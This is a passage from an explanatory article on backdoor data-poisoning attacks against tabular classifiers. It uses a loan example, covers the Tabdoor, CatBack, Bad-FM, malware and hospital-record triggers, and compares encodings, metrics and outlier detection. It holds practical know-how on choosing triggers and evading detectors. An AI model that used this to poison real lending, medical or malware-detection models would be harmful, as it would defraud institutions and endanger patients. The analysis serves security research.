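# Backdoor attacks on tabular models: how mixed numerical and categorical columns complicate the trigger

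## Backdoors, poisoned rows and tabular models

A backdoor attack changes how a machine-learning model is trained so that it outputs a class the attacker wants (the target class) when an input carries a pattern the attacker chose in advance (the trigger). The model still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. Much of the early work attacked image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them.

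The same attack works on tabular data, meaning the rows and columns of a spreadsheet or database. Lenders, hospitals and fraud departments train many of their models on this kind of data. Most of the evidence here comes from two studies by overlapping teams. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) presented the attack that later papers call Tabdoor. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) introduced an attack that can alter numerical and categorical columns together.

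Suppose a lender keeps a table of 10,000 past loan applications. It has two numerical columns, income and age, and two categorical columns, occupation and housing status. The label is "approve" or "reject". An applicant with poor prospects gets 200 altered rows into the table before the lender trains a model on it. Each altered row is labelled "approve" and has age 41, occupation "clerk" and housing status "with relatives". None of these three values is odd by itself, but hardly any genuine applicant has all of them. The trained model handles normal applications as it should, but approves anyone who enters that combination. Pleiter and colleagues describe much the same motive, with a loan applicant manipulating the model's estimate of their ability to repay.

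Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored model as two networks, one that does the real task and one that looks for the trigger, joined by a last layer that lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user fixes the model's architecture, but training on poisoned data can find a single set of weights that does both jobs. In a decision tree, the backdoor could be as simple as three extra tests (age 41, clerk, with relatives) that end in "approve".

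### Definitions and measures

Let $x$ be a row with $d$ columns, $y$ its label, and $F_\theta$ a model with parameters $\theta$. The trigger function $T$ takes any row and returns the same row with the trigger in it. In the loan example it overwrites three columns and leaves the fourth alone:

$$T(\text{income}, \text{age}, \text{occupation}, \text{housing}) = (\text{income}, 41, \text{clerk}, \text{with relatives})$$

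Pleiter and colleagues overwrite values in the row with fixed ones. Tajalli and colleagues instead add a fixed vector to the row and clip the result to each column's range, so the final values differ from row to row.

If $n$ is the number of training rows and $m$ of them are poisoned, training on the table means solving

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n-m} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(T(x_j)), y_t) \right]$$

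where $y_t$ is the target class and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The lender carries out this minimisation with an ordinary training program and doesn't know that the second sum is there. This is the form for an attack that sets the label of every poisoned row to $y_t$.

The poisoning rate is $\epsilon = m/n$, so 200 poisoned rows in 10,000 give a rate of 2%. Tajalli and colleagues overwrite existing rows, whereas Pleiter and colleagues write the poisoned table as the old table plus the poisoned rows, which would make the true share $m/(n+m)$. At a rate of 2%, that share is 1.96%, so the difference is negligible at the rates in question.

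The attack success rate is the share of triggered test rows that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. Over $k$ test rows:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\left(F_{\theta^*}(T(x_j)) = y_t\right)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The choice of test rows matters a good deal. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, who attacked federated learning (several parties train a shared model without pooling their data), first removed every test row whose true label was already the target class. The formulas in the two main studies contain no such exclusion. Without it, if 76% of the test rows belong to the target class, a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger's values would still score 76%.

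Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on rows without the trigger. Baseline accuracy is the same quantity for the same kind of model with parameters $\theta_0$ from unpoisoned data:

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\left(F_{\theta^*}(x_i) = y_i\right), \qquad \text{BA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}\left(F_{\theta_0}(x_i) = y_i\right)$$

The attacker wants an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%. They also want BA − CA to be near zero, because the lender will probably reject a model that performs worse than expected.

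Other measures show problems that these miss. *Clean accuracy on the target class alone* comes from *Narcissus* (2022), an attack developed outside the tabular setting. In the loan example, it would be the accuracy on applicants who deserve approval. If there are few such applicants, this accuracy can fall with little change in overall accuracy. *Success with a wrong trigger*, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), is the share of rows outside the target class that the model assigns to it when they carry a pattern other than the real trigger. It should be 0%. For example, a 52-year-old clerk who lives with relatives should not get automatic approval.

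The last is the collision rate, the share of clean rows that carry the trigger's values by chance. For a trigger that overwrites columns, these are exactly the rows that $T$ leaves unchanged:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left(T(x_i) = x_i\right)$$

The sum runs over the clean table. In a table of common values, genuine rows can match the trigger, which limits the attacker. Images rarely have this problem because few photographs happen to contain the attacker's sticker. Each genuine row for a 41-year-old clerk with relatives and a "reject" label counteracts the backdoor during training, and each such clerk who applies later may be wrongly approved and so expose the backdoor.

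### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

An adversarial example requires no access to training. An applicant discovers that a lender's untampered model rejects an income of 29,900 and approves one of 30,100, so he reports the higher figure. He exploits a boundary the model already had, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and chooses the trigger.

Other attacks tamper with training but have a different aim. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) explains that availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A rival who flips labels throughout the loan table would be doing this, and the lender could notice by testing the model on held-out applications. Targeted poisoning makes the model misjudge one row, or a handful, that the attacker has picked beforehand and leaves unchanged.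 Only a backdoor attack also alters the input at test time, according to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) states in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that, among known attacks, only backdoors need control of both training data and test data. The need to control test data is easy to overlook for tables. A loan applicant, for example, must be able to enter the trigger when he applies. He can probably misstate his housing status, but a lender may check income against payslips, which would make a trigger that depends on income of little use to him.

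In tables, a backdoor can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. Pleiter and colleagues note that changing one important column can change a clean model's prediction. If the loan trigger raised everyone's income to 200,000, a clean model would also approve most triggered rows, and the poisoned rows would explain little of a high attack success rate. Researchers can check for this by applying the trigger to an unpoisoned model and measuring how often it predicts the target class.

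### What the attacker controls and knows

Pleiter and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, the attacker controls part of the data, for example as a broker who passes applications to the lender or as someone who publishes a table for others to download. In the second, the lender outsources training to a dishonest party. Gu and colleagues describe this second case in detail. The user sends the architecture and training data, gets back trained parameters, and accepts them only if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. The dishonest trainer never sees the validation set but can do almost anything else, including changing labels and learning rates or setting the parameters by hand.

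A lender who trained on a poisoned table can search it for suspicious rows, but one who bought training as a service may never see the poisoned rows and has only the model to inspect.

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, architecture and settings, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system, with grey-box attackers in between. The tabular papers use these terms more loosely. The attacker in Tabdoor has access to the training data but doesn't know the model, and Pleiter and colleagues call this grey-box. Tajalli and colleagues call nearly the same attacker black-box. In their main threat model, the attacker has the complete training table in both the white-box and black-box cases, and "black-box" means only that he doesn't know the victim model's architecture and can't control its training. He then designs the trigger on a surrogate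 model he trains himself and hopes it also works on the victim's model. By NIST's definitions, this is a grey-box attack by a fairly well-informed attacker.

An attacker could be much weaker. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), a study of images, considers a single data supplier who provides examples of only one class and knows neither the model nor anyone else's data. In lending, the equivalent would be a broker who contributes only approved applications.

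Such a broker would have to mount a clean-label attack, in which he writes the trigger into rows already labeled "approve" and leaves all labels unchanged. A dirty-label attacker can also add the trigger to rejected applications and change their labels to "approve". Dirty-label poisoning trains the backdoor more strongly, because only the trigger explains the label in those rows. In a clean-label row, income and the other unchanged columns may already explain the approval, so the model relies less on the trigger. The advantage of a clean-label attack is that a person who reads through the table finds no label that looks wrong.

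Poisoning rates for clean-label and dirty-label attacks are not directly comparable. Pleiter and colleagues calculate clean-label rates as a share of the target class. In their Forest Cover Type experiment, that class has 6,075 training rows, so a rate of 1% means about 60 rows, or 0.016% of the whole training table. For dirty-label attacks, Tajalli and colleagues pick rows at random from the whole table, including rows already in the target class. Where that class makes up 76% of the table, roughly three quarters of the "dirty-label" rows keep their original label.

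### The models

Gradient-boosted trees are still a standard choice for tabular data. A decision tree puts a row through a series of tests on single columns, such as whether income is above 30,000. Boosting adds trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Both studies use XGBoost, an implementation of this method. Its output changes in jumps as the input changes, so an attacker has no gradient to use in improving a trigger.

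TabNet is a neural network that processes a row in several steps. At each step, a learned mask selects the columns the network uses, so the masks also give some indication of what a prediction relied on. Pleiter and colleagues group TabNet with transformers, which are networks built around attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input by their relevance.

FT-Transformer turns the value in every column, numerical or categorical, into a learned vector. Attention layers then update each column's vector using the others, so the network can detect combinations such as a certain occupation with a certain age.

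SAINT also applies attention between columns and adds attention between rows, so its prediction for one applicant can depend on other applicants in the same batch.

The four models often perform about equally well on ordinary data. On Adult Census Income, Tajalli and colleagues measured baseline accuracies between 85.0% and 86.4% across the four models and three ways of encoding the categories.

### The benchmark tables

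Six public tables recur in the experiments. The figures below describe them after preprocessing. The LOAN figures and the Forest Cover Type row count come from Pleiter and colleagues, and the rest come from Tajalli and colleagues.

| Table | What the model predicts | Rows | Numerical columns | Categorical columns | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | Income above or below $50,000 | 32,561 | 5 | 7 | 76% / 24% |
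| Bank Marketing | Whether a client takes out a term deposit | 11,162 | 6 | 9 | 53% / 47% |
| Forest Cover Type | Which of 7 kinds of forest covers a plot | about 581,000 | 10 | 44 | 36%, 49%, 6%, 0.6%, 1.7%, 3%, 3.7% |
| Credit Card Fraud | Legitimate or fraudulent payment | 284,807 | 30 | 0 | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| HIGGS | Higgs signal or background in simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0 | 47% / 53% |
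| LOAN | Loan status | about 589,000 | 60 | 8 | two classes, shares not given |

Tajalli and colleagues list 588,892 rows for Forest Cover Type, which looks like an error. Their outlier tests on that table cover 464,809 training rows. The same tests on Adult Census Income cover 80% of the table, and if the split was the same for Forest Cover Type, the full table has about 581,000 rows. 588,892 rounds to the size the earlier study gives for LOAN, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column.

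LOAN, a dataset of loans from the company Lending Club, is closest to the running example. The name covers more than one version of the table, and a result on one may not hold on another. The version Xie and colleagues prepared has 1,808,534 rows, 91 features and nine loan statuses.

A model that called every payment in Credit Card Fraud legitimate would be right about 99.8% of the time. Baseline accuracies on that dataset run from 99.87% to 99.95%, so a model could stop detecting fraud entirely with almost no drop in clean accuracy. Credit Card Fraud and HIGGS also have no categorical columns, so the experiments' evidence on triggers in mixed columns has to come from the other four datasets. Of those, Forest Cover Type is a special case because its 44 categorical columns are all 0/1 indicators that encode just two attributes, wilderness area and soil type.

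## Why mixed columns restrict the choice of trigger

The loan trigger of age 41, clerk and "with relatives" is a guess. The applicant chose the three values by hand. Attackers on images can be more systematic. They can run an algorithm that searches for the pattern with the strongest effect on a model and the least visible change. Mixed columns get in the way of this search, for reasons that form a short argument:

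1. The attacker must be able to write the trigger as a valid row of the original table.
2. The search works by small numerical steps that follow the gradient of a model's loss.
3. A categorical column has no small steps, because nothing lies between "clerk" and "driver".

So a search designed for images will tend to end in a trigger that nobody can enter into a table.

Both main studies make a similar argument. Another version of *Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that categories exclude one another, which leaves the attacker far fewer possible triggers than an image does. A trigger that breaks this rule may stand out as an anomaly. Tajalli and colleagues add that earlier attackers on tables therefore relied on rules of thumb and mostly altered numerical columns. They claim only that optimisation becomes harder, not impossible.

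Each step of the search changes the trigger $\delta$ like this:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta \, \nabla_\delta \, \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x + \delta), y_t)$$

The gradient gives how quickly the loss rises as each entry of the row rises, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In an image, a step might take a pixel from 120 to 120.3. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the attacker has to round back to 120, but with 256 levels, rounding never moves a pixel by more than 0.2% of its range. Rounding affects age and income in much the same way. Occupation has only a few values, and they have no order, so there is no obvious nearest value to round to.

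Some attackers have less need for a valid row. A dishonest training company could put encoded numbers straight into the training data without starting from a raw row. But someone still has to activate the backdoor later through the lender's application form, which offers only real occupations.

### One loan row in three encodings

An applicant might be a 52-year-old driver who rents and has an income of 24,000. The occupation column might have four categories: clerk, driver, nurse and teacher. A neural network can't multiply a weight by the word "driver", so the attacker has to turn the column into numbers before computing a gradient on his surrogate model.

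**One-hot encoding** replaces the column with four 0/1 columns, one per category, and each row has a 1 in exactly one of them. The driver becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose the gradient on these entries stays at (−0.6, 0.3, −0.4, 0.1) for three steps and the step size is 0.5.

| | Clerk | Driver | Nurse | Teacher | After rounding each entry | After keeping only the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
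| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | driver | driver |
| Step 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.20 | −0.05 | driver | driver |
| Step 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | clerk and driver | driver |
| Step 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.15 | clerk, driver and nurse | clerk |

The first step sets the "clerk" entry to 0.3. The surrogate can still compute a prediction, since it only does arithmetic on four numbers, but no application form contains such a value. If the attacker rounds each entry separately, he gets an applicant with two occupations, then three. If he keeps only the largest entry, the row is always valid, but the first two steps have no effect and the third changes the category. The loss may then jump, because the surrogate may have responded to the mixture of clerk and nurse, and "clerk" alone may have much less effect.

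Distance is also a poor measure of how similar two categories are. Under one-hot encoding, any two categories are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a clerk is as far from a driver as from a teacher. If the attacker has scaled income to run from 0 to 1, changing someone's occupation moves them further than raising their income from the lowest in the table to the highest. A search that penalises distance will therefore tend to put the trigger in the numerical columns.

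The same thing happens when columns are measured in standard deviations. A 0/1 column in which a share $p$ of rows has a 1 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is at most 0.5, so flipping an entry always changes it by at least 2 standard deviations. In an experiment on adversarial examples, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) keeps only numerical columns and allows changes of at most 0.5 standard deviations per column. That limit would have prevented an attacker from changing a category even if the categorical columns had been kept.

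Although the attacker can't follow the gradient through categories in small steps, he can still use it to estimate roughly what each complete swap would do, by subtracting the driver's entry from the new category's entry. Moving to clerk gives −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9, to nurse −0.7 and to teacher −0.2, so he should try clerk first. These are straight-line estimates for a large jump, so he has to check them by running the surrogate on the real swap.

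**Ordinal encoding** replaces each category with an integer. If occupations are numbered alphabetically, clerk is 0, driver is 1, nurse is 2 and teacher is 3. If an attacker changes a driver's value from 1 to 1.3, it rounds back to driver, but 1.6 rounds to nurse. As long as the attacker keeps the number between 0 and 3, rounding always gives one valid occupation, which is an advantage over one-hot encoding.

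To get from driver to teacher, the search has to pass through nurse. If the surrogate rejects nurses more often than drivers, the gradient pushes the search back, even if teacher would have been the best choice. The distances between codes are also arbitrary. If the lender renamed "clerk" to "office clerk", driver would become 0, nurse 1 and office clerk 2, so clerks and teachers would become neighbours although no applicant had changed. Models such as FT-Transformer use the integer only to look up a vector, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the integer.

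An attack that does a lot of damage in this numerical view may not be feasible on the raw table. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers attacks other than backdoors on 16 tables with mixed columns, all in ordinal form. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables, which classify a new row by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time. One attack, rank warp, lowered one model's average performance by 17 percentage points and another's by 21. An attacker who had to supply a table with categories written as words would still need to convert every altered integer back into a category, and the attack could lose part of its effect.

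**Learned embeddings** replace each category with a vector that the model adjusts during training. Suppose the surrogate has learned (0.9, 0.2) for clerk, (−0.4, 0.7) for driver, (0.1, −0.8) for nurse and (0.8, 0.9) for teacher. A step of (0.5, −0.2) moves the driver's vector to (0.1, 0.5), which belongs to no occupation. The closest vector is still the driver's, 0.54 away, so mapping the point back to the nearest occupation undoes the step. Repeating the step from (0.1, 0.5) leads to (0.6, 0.3), where the closest vector is the clerk's, 0.32 away.

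Distance between these vectors has some meaning, because occupations that affect predictions in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. But that meaning applies only to one trained model. The lender's model will have different vectors, and so will the attacker's surrogate if he retrains it from another random start. The surrogate has also trained only on the four occupation vectors, so a low loss at (0.6, 0.3) is weak evidence of a low loss at clerk.

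Tajalli and colleagues avoid some of these restrictions with a form of frequency encoding, which gives each category a number based on how often it occurs, but they too have to round to a real category at the end.

### Ranges, linked columns and columns nobody can edit

Numerical columns also restrict the trigger, because their ranges differ. Every pixel in a greyscale image has a value from 0 to 255, so one trigger value works anywhere in the image. Pleiter and colleagues give the example of 40,000, which is a reasonable income but an absurd age. Scaling the columns to a common range solves only part of this problem, because their distributions still have different shapes.

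Pleiter and colleagues placed a trigger in one numerical column at a time, setting it to the column's maximum plus 10% of its range. In HIGGS, FT-Transformer learned the trigger almost perfectly from about 20 poisoned rows (0.005%) when it was in the column m_bb, but 20 times as many rows weren't enough when it was in "jet 1 phi". In Forest Cover Type, the attack success rate was close to zero at low poisoning rates when the trigger was in the column Aspect. They suspect that the trigger value was too close to common genuine values, since Aspect has many rows near the ends of its range.

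Aspect is also a compass direction from 0 to 360 degrees, so adding 10% gives 396, which isn't a valid direction. The same formula gives an elevation of 4,057 metres, which is higher than any plot in the table. One formula can therefore produce an unusual value in one column and an impossible value in another.

Tables also have no spatial order. A network can recognise a sticker on a stop sign partly from its shape, but a lender can shuffle the columns of a loan table without losing any information. When Tajalli and colleagues adapted BadNets to tables, they replaced a square covering about 8% of an image with changes to 8% of the columns, which is one of the 12 columns in Adult Census Income. The lack of spatial order probably restricts the attacker less than the other differences do, because he can specify which columns to alter even though he can't draw a shape.

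A more serious problem is whether the attacker can edit the columns. For the LOAN dataset, Pleiter and colleagues put their three-column triggers in the loan's grade, sub-grade and interest rate. Lending Club assigned all three, so these experiments fit a dishonest employee or data supplier better than the loan applicant in the study's motivating example. One of the triggers also sets the grade to 8, but Lending Club's grades are the letters A to G. The model accepts 8 because preprocessing had already turned the letters into integers, but no grade in the original table corresponds to it.

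Finally, values that are valid individually can be impossible or implausible together. A trigger that sets occupation to "retired" is plausible for a 70-year-old applicant but not for a 19-year-old. Adult Census Income has columns for marital status and family relationship, so a trigger that changes only one could produce a record that lists someone as both a husband and never married. In LOAN, a sub-grade such as B5 is only possible with a grade of B.

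Even values that are very common individually may not occur together. For their in-range trigger, which uses only values that occur in the chosen columns, Pleiter and colleagues set three columns to their modes (their most common values), and no row in their tables had all three. Part of the reason in LOAN may be that Lending Club priced loans by sub-grade, so the most common interest rate may not have gone with the most common sub-grade. If so, the trigger has the zero collision rate that makes it reliable partly because it combines values the company would not have given the same loan.

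### The hard case of Forest Cover Type

The 44 "categorical" columns of Forest Cover Type are one-hot columns, 4 for the wilderness area and 40 for the soil type. Each plot has one wilderness area and one soil type, so at most 4 × 40 = 160 settings of the 44 columns are valid. An algorithm that treats them as independent binary columns allows $2^{44}$ settings, about 17.6 trillion, of which at most about one in 110 billion is valid.

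Changing just one of these columns in a genuine plot's row makes the row invalid. Changing a 1 to 0 leaves the plot with no soil type or no wilderness area, and changing a 0 to 1 gives it two. To change the soil type validly, the attacker has to change two columns at once. A trigger that must work on any plot has to set one soil column to 1 and the other 39 to 0.

Tajalli and colleagues don't appear to enforce this. They list the table as having 44 categorical columns, and their method rounds each column to a value it can take. For these columns, rounding guarantees only that each value is 0 or 1. They don't describe any step that compares one column with another.

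Their search may even push towards invalid rows. It rewards successful attacks but also penalises distance from the mode of each column. No wilderness area covers half of the plots, and the most common soil type covers about a fifth, so the mode of all 44 wilderness and soil columns is 0. A row with these modes would describe a plot with no wilderness area and no soil type. Tajalli and colleagues don't report how many poisoned rows came close to this, which would depend on how strongly the rest of the loss counteracted the penalty.

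Invalid rows may not explain the attack's success on this table. In the same comparison, versions of BadNets and Tabdoor that altered only numerical columns had attack success rates between 99.77% and 100%, and CatBack had rates between 99.97% and 100%. Because Forest Cover Type is easy to attack without changing the 44 columns, results on it provide little evidence about whether a valid categorical trigger works.

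Invalid rows would matter more for concealment. A defender could add up the 40 soil columns in each row and flag every row where the sum isn't 1. This takes one line of code, needs no outlier detector and would not flag any genuine plot. The attacker can easily avoid this by merging the 44 columns back into two, choosing a wilderness area and a soil type, and expanding them again, but would still have to check that the soil occurs in that area and at that elevation.

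The other attacks mostly avoid the problem. Pleiter and colleagues altered only numerical columns in Forest Cover Type, where their three-column triggers used elevation and the distances to roads and fire ignition points. They also assume that the attacker can feed the model any input at test time, so the trigger doesn't have to be something a form would accept. Nassiri and colleagues also kept only numerical columns for their backdoor. Their strongest trigger sets chosen columns to 10 standard deviations above the mean. In a 0/1 column, a 1 is that far above the mean only if about one row in 101 has a 1.

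Work on adversarial examples has gone further. Nassiri and colleagues cite attacks that change only editable columns, as well as FENCE, which models dependencies between columns, and CaFA, which combines gradient steps with a database's integrity rules. They did not enforce such rules in their own test on adversarial examples, and they acknowledge that the altered rows may not correspond to possible network traffic. A backdoor attacker could use these methods by repairing the row after each step, much as in the one-hot example, though the repair would undo some of the progress.

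### Why not just choose a category by hand?

An attacker can also choose a trigger without computing a gradient. He can write "clerk" into 200 rows, label them "approve", and later write "clerk" on his own application. The value is valid under every encoding. Tajalli and colleagues describe two such attacks. One used a fixed value of "sex" as part of its trigger, and the other, Bad-FM, set four important columns to rare values.

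I think this objection is right about feasibility. (A valid trigger is always available.)

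## Triggers made of rare categories, binary features and missing entries

If an attacker picks a common category such as "clerk" by hand, the many genuine rows with that value weaken its link to the attacker's target label. An occupation with only two genuine rows largely avoids this problem, but it may stand out to anyone who sorts the column by frequency. Before Tajalli and colleagues used gradients to optimise categorical triggers, attackers chose discrete values by counting them or by measuring their influence on a model.

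### The rarest value in a column

*BAD-FM* (Meng, Gong and Chen, 2024) attacks models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. Most columns in this kind of data are categorical, and some, such as device identifiers, can have a very large number of categories. According to Tajalli and colleagues, the attack ranks columns by their average weight in the model's embedding layer and sets each of the top four to its least frequent value.

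The models combine a deep network with a factorization machine, which gives every category $c$ a weight $w_c$ and a vector $v_c$. If $c_i$ is the category in column $i$, the factorization machine scores a row as

$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_{c_i} + \sum_{i<j} v_{c_i} \cdot v_{c_j}$$

When a model represents each category as a vector, products of these vectors let it learn that two categories matter together. A training row provides a gradient only for the vectors of the categories it contains, which gives rare categories an advantage as triggers. If a category has 3 genuine rows and an attacker adds 400 poisoned ones, the attacker supplies 400 of the 403 rows that train its vector. If the category had 10 million genuine rows, the same 400 would make up about 0.004% of the total.

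This may explain why poisoning such a small share of the rows was enough. Meng and colleagues tested Bad-FM on four datasets (Huawei, Criteo, Avazu and KDD) and report an attack success rate "as high as 100%" at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. Other attacks on tables commonly use rates of 1% or 2%, but the lower rate doesn't show that Bad-FM needs fewer poisoned rows, because click logs can be very large. In a log of 40 million rows, 0.001% is 400 rows, which would be 1.2% of the Adult Census Income table.

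The 100% figure is also a best case and lacks independent confirmation. Tajalli and colleagues found no published code, could not reproduce the results, and left Bad-FM out of their comparison.

Rare values are easier to hide in some tables than in others. In a column of device identifiers, thousands of values may occur only once, so another rare one does not stand out. The poisoned rows also make the value more common, which could lift it above the minimum count that many click-prediction systems require before they give a category its own vector. The combination is harder to hide, because the same four values would appear together in 400 rows and perhaps in no others. If the attacker relabelled those rows, they would also all have the same label.

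### Columns and values chosen by their influence

An attacker can also look for common values that have little effect on the model's current predictions. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, attacked models that use 2,351 features of each Windows program to classify it as benign or malicious. Security companies often train these models on files that anyone can submit, but antivirus engines supply the labels, so the attacker has to use a clean-label attack. The attacker submits harmless programs that carry the trigger, then releases malware that carries it too.

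They chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one row into a contribution from each column. A positive contribution pushes the model towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". The attacker adds up the absolute contributions of each column over all rows and takes the columns with the largest totals. He could then set each to its rarest value, much as Bad-FM does, or to the value $v$ that minimises

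$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x:\,x_j = v} |S_j(x)|$$

where $c_v$ is the number of rows with value $v$ in column $j$, and $S_j(x)$ is the column's contribution in row $x$. The first term penalises rare values and the second penalises values that already influence the model strongly. A value found in 2 programs with total contributions of 0.1 scores 0.6. One found in 500 programs with a total of 0.3 scores 0.302, so the attacker would prefer it.

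With this rule, an 8-feature trigger worked against LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program similar to XGBoost. After Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 files (1% of the training set), the model detected less than 3% of the triggered malware on average. They counted only malware that a clean model had recognised, so the clean model's mistakes didn't inflate the result. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was harder to attack and still detected about 5% of triggered malware at the same poisoning rate, even with a 32-feature trigger.

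### Triggers that must leave a working file

Those results are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in benign files. In practice, the attacker has to edit a program so that it produces those values and still runs. Most of the 2,351 features come from hashing, which makes it extremely difficult to find an edit that gives a chosen value. Severi and colleagues dropped these, which left 35. They then cut the list to 17 by removing features that depend on others, such as the total number of sections in a file, which rises whenever the attacker adds a writable section.

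They describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as slight, but it looks larger in some of their own figures. In the runs they used to test defences, LightGBM still detected 56% of triggered malware at a poisoning rate of 1%. They had to double the rate to 2% to get results comparable to those of the unrestricted attack.

They also ran altered programs in a sandbox. Benign programs always kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware remained malicious. An attacker with plenty of malware to choose from can tolerate this, but a loan applicant has only one application, so a trigger that fails for a third of applicants is a greater risk to him.

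The Drebin dataset of Android apps has only binary columns, which record whether an app has each of more than 545,000 features. Removing a feature might break an app, so Severi and colleagues only changed zeros to ones, and only for permissions and hardware components, which an attacker can add with one line in the app's manifest file. A 30-feature trigger at a poisoning rate of 2% reduced the detection of triggered malware to 43%. An app can request any number of permissions, so each flip is valid on its own, unlike a flip in the mutually exclusive soil columns of Forest Cover Type.

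### Common values in an uncommon combination

Choosing each value separately can produce a combination that never occurs in real data, even when every value is common. Severi and colleagues found that once they had chosen three or four features, no genuine file had the whole combination. Pleiter and colleagues' in-range trigger set three features to their most common values, and no genuine record had all three.

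Severi and colleagues also built triggers one column at a time. The attacker picks the column that pushes the model most strongly towards "benign", and a common value in it that does the same. He then discards every file without that value and repeats the process on the rest. The complete trigger must therefore appear in at least one genuine file, and in practice it appeared in hundreds or thousands. In a loan table, this method could combine "husband" with "never married" only if a genuine row already did. It could still put "retired" into a 19-year-old's application, because it checks the trigger's columns only against one another.

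The table below compares the three methods against LightGBM, using the 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files. The outlier detector is Isolation Forest, which flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

| How the attacker chose values | Triggered malware still detected | Poisoned files removed | Genuine benign files removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest value in each column | 59% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
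| Common value with little influence | 56% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Values found together in benign files | 83% | 204 | 8,927 |

When the attacker chose common values independently of one another, the detector removed every poisoned file, along with just under 4% of the genuine benign ones. When the attacker used values that really occur together, the detector missed almost all the poisoned files, but the backdoor then let through only 17% of the malware. For this model and these features, the attacker had to choose between a stronger backdoor and better concealment.

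This test favored the defender because Severi and colleagues gave the detector only the 32 most important features, assuming the defender knows the attacker will target such features. When they ran it on all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

### Noise in hospital records

In hospital records, an attacker can use another discrete property, whether a value is present. The first attack on such records did not change which values were missing. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, targeted models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Each of the 21,139 records has 17 variables over 48 hours, and about 57% of the entries are missing. Five variables are categorical, such as a score for eye opening in a coma. These categories have an order, unlike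 occupations, so the attackers could treat them as integers when they generated the trigger.

The trigger is numerical noise that imitates how each variable changes over time. For variable $i$, the attacker estimates a 48 × 48 covariance matrix $C_i$, which records how the values at different hours vary together. He then draws a random series $t_i$ with that covariance. A patient's height barely changes, so the noise shifts all 48 heights by nearly the same amount, whereas the noise for blood pressure can rise and fall. He scales the series so that its Mahalanobis distance,

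$$d(t_i) = \sqrt{t_i^\top C_i^{-1} t_i}$$

is 2. This distance measures a change relative to the variable's normal variation. A random series with the same covariance would have an average distance of about 6.9, so the trigger is less than a third of the usual size.

The attacker adds noise only where a measurement exists. This keeps the pattern of missing values realistic, but each patient's record contains a different part of the trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was about 97%. It was higher in a hypothetical setting where the attacker knew how the hospital filled in missing values and could add noise to those entries too.

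### The gaps as the trigger

A year later, *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of missing entries as the trigger. Before training, the hospital's software imputes missing entries by copying the patient's last known value, or using a default if there isn't one. It also creates a mask, a table of 48 × 17 = 816 zeros and ones that marks which entries are real measurements. Models often take the mask as input because it improves their accuracy.

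The attacker chooses one mask as the trigger and edits records to match it, deleting measurements where the mask has a 0 and filling any gaps where it has a 1 with the values that imputation would have produced. The numbers given to the model may change little, but all 816 mask entries now match the trigger.

This pattern was much easier for models to learn than noise, probably because it is identical in every poisoned record. With a simple linear model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, whereas the 2021 attack needed 3%. The attack usually did little damage to ordinary predictions, except when the attacker wanted dying patients classified as survivors and poisoned 5% of the training data. Only 13.5% of the training records were deaths, so the attacker had relabelled more than a third of them.

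The attack can also target a subgroup. Joe and colleagues (2022) applied a mask to the records of patients over 80 kg and changed their labels, then applied the same mask to the records of some lighter patients without changing their labels. This made the mask's effect depend more on weight, so the backdoor combined a discrete pattern with a numerical condition.

### When a gap looks natural

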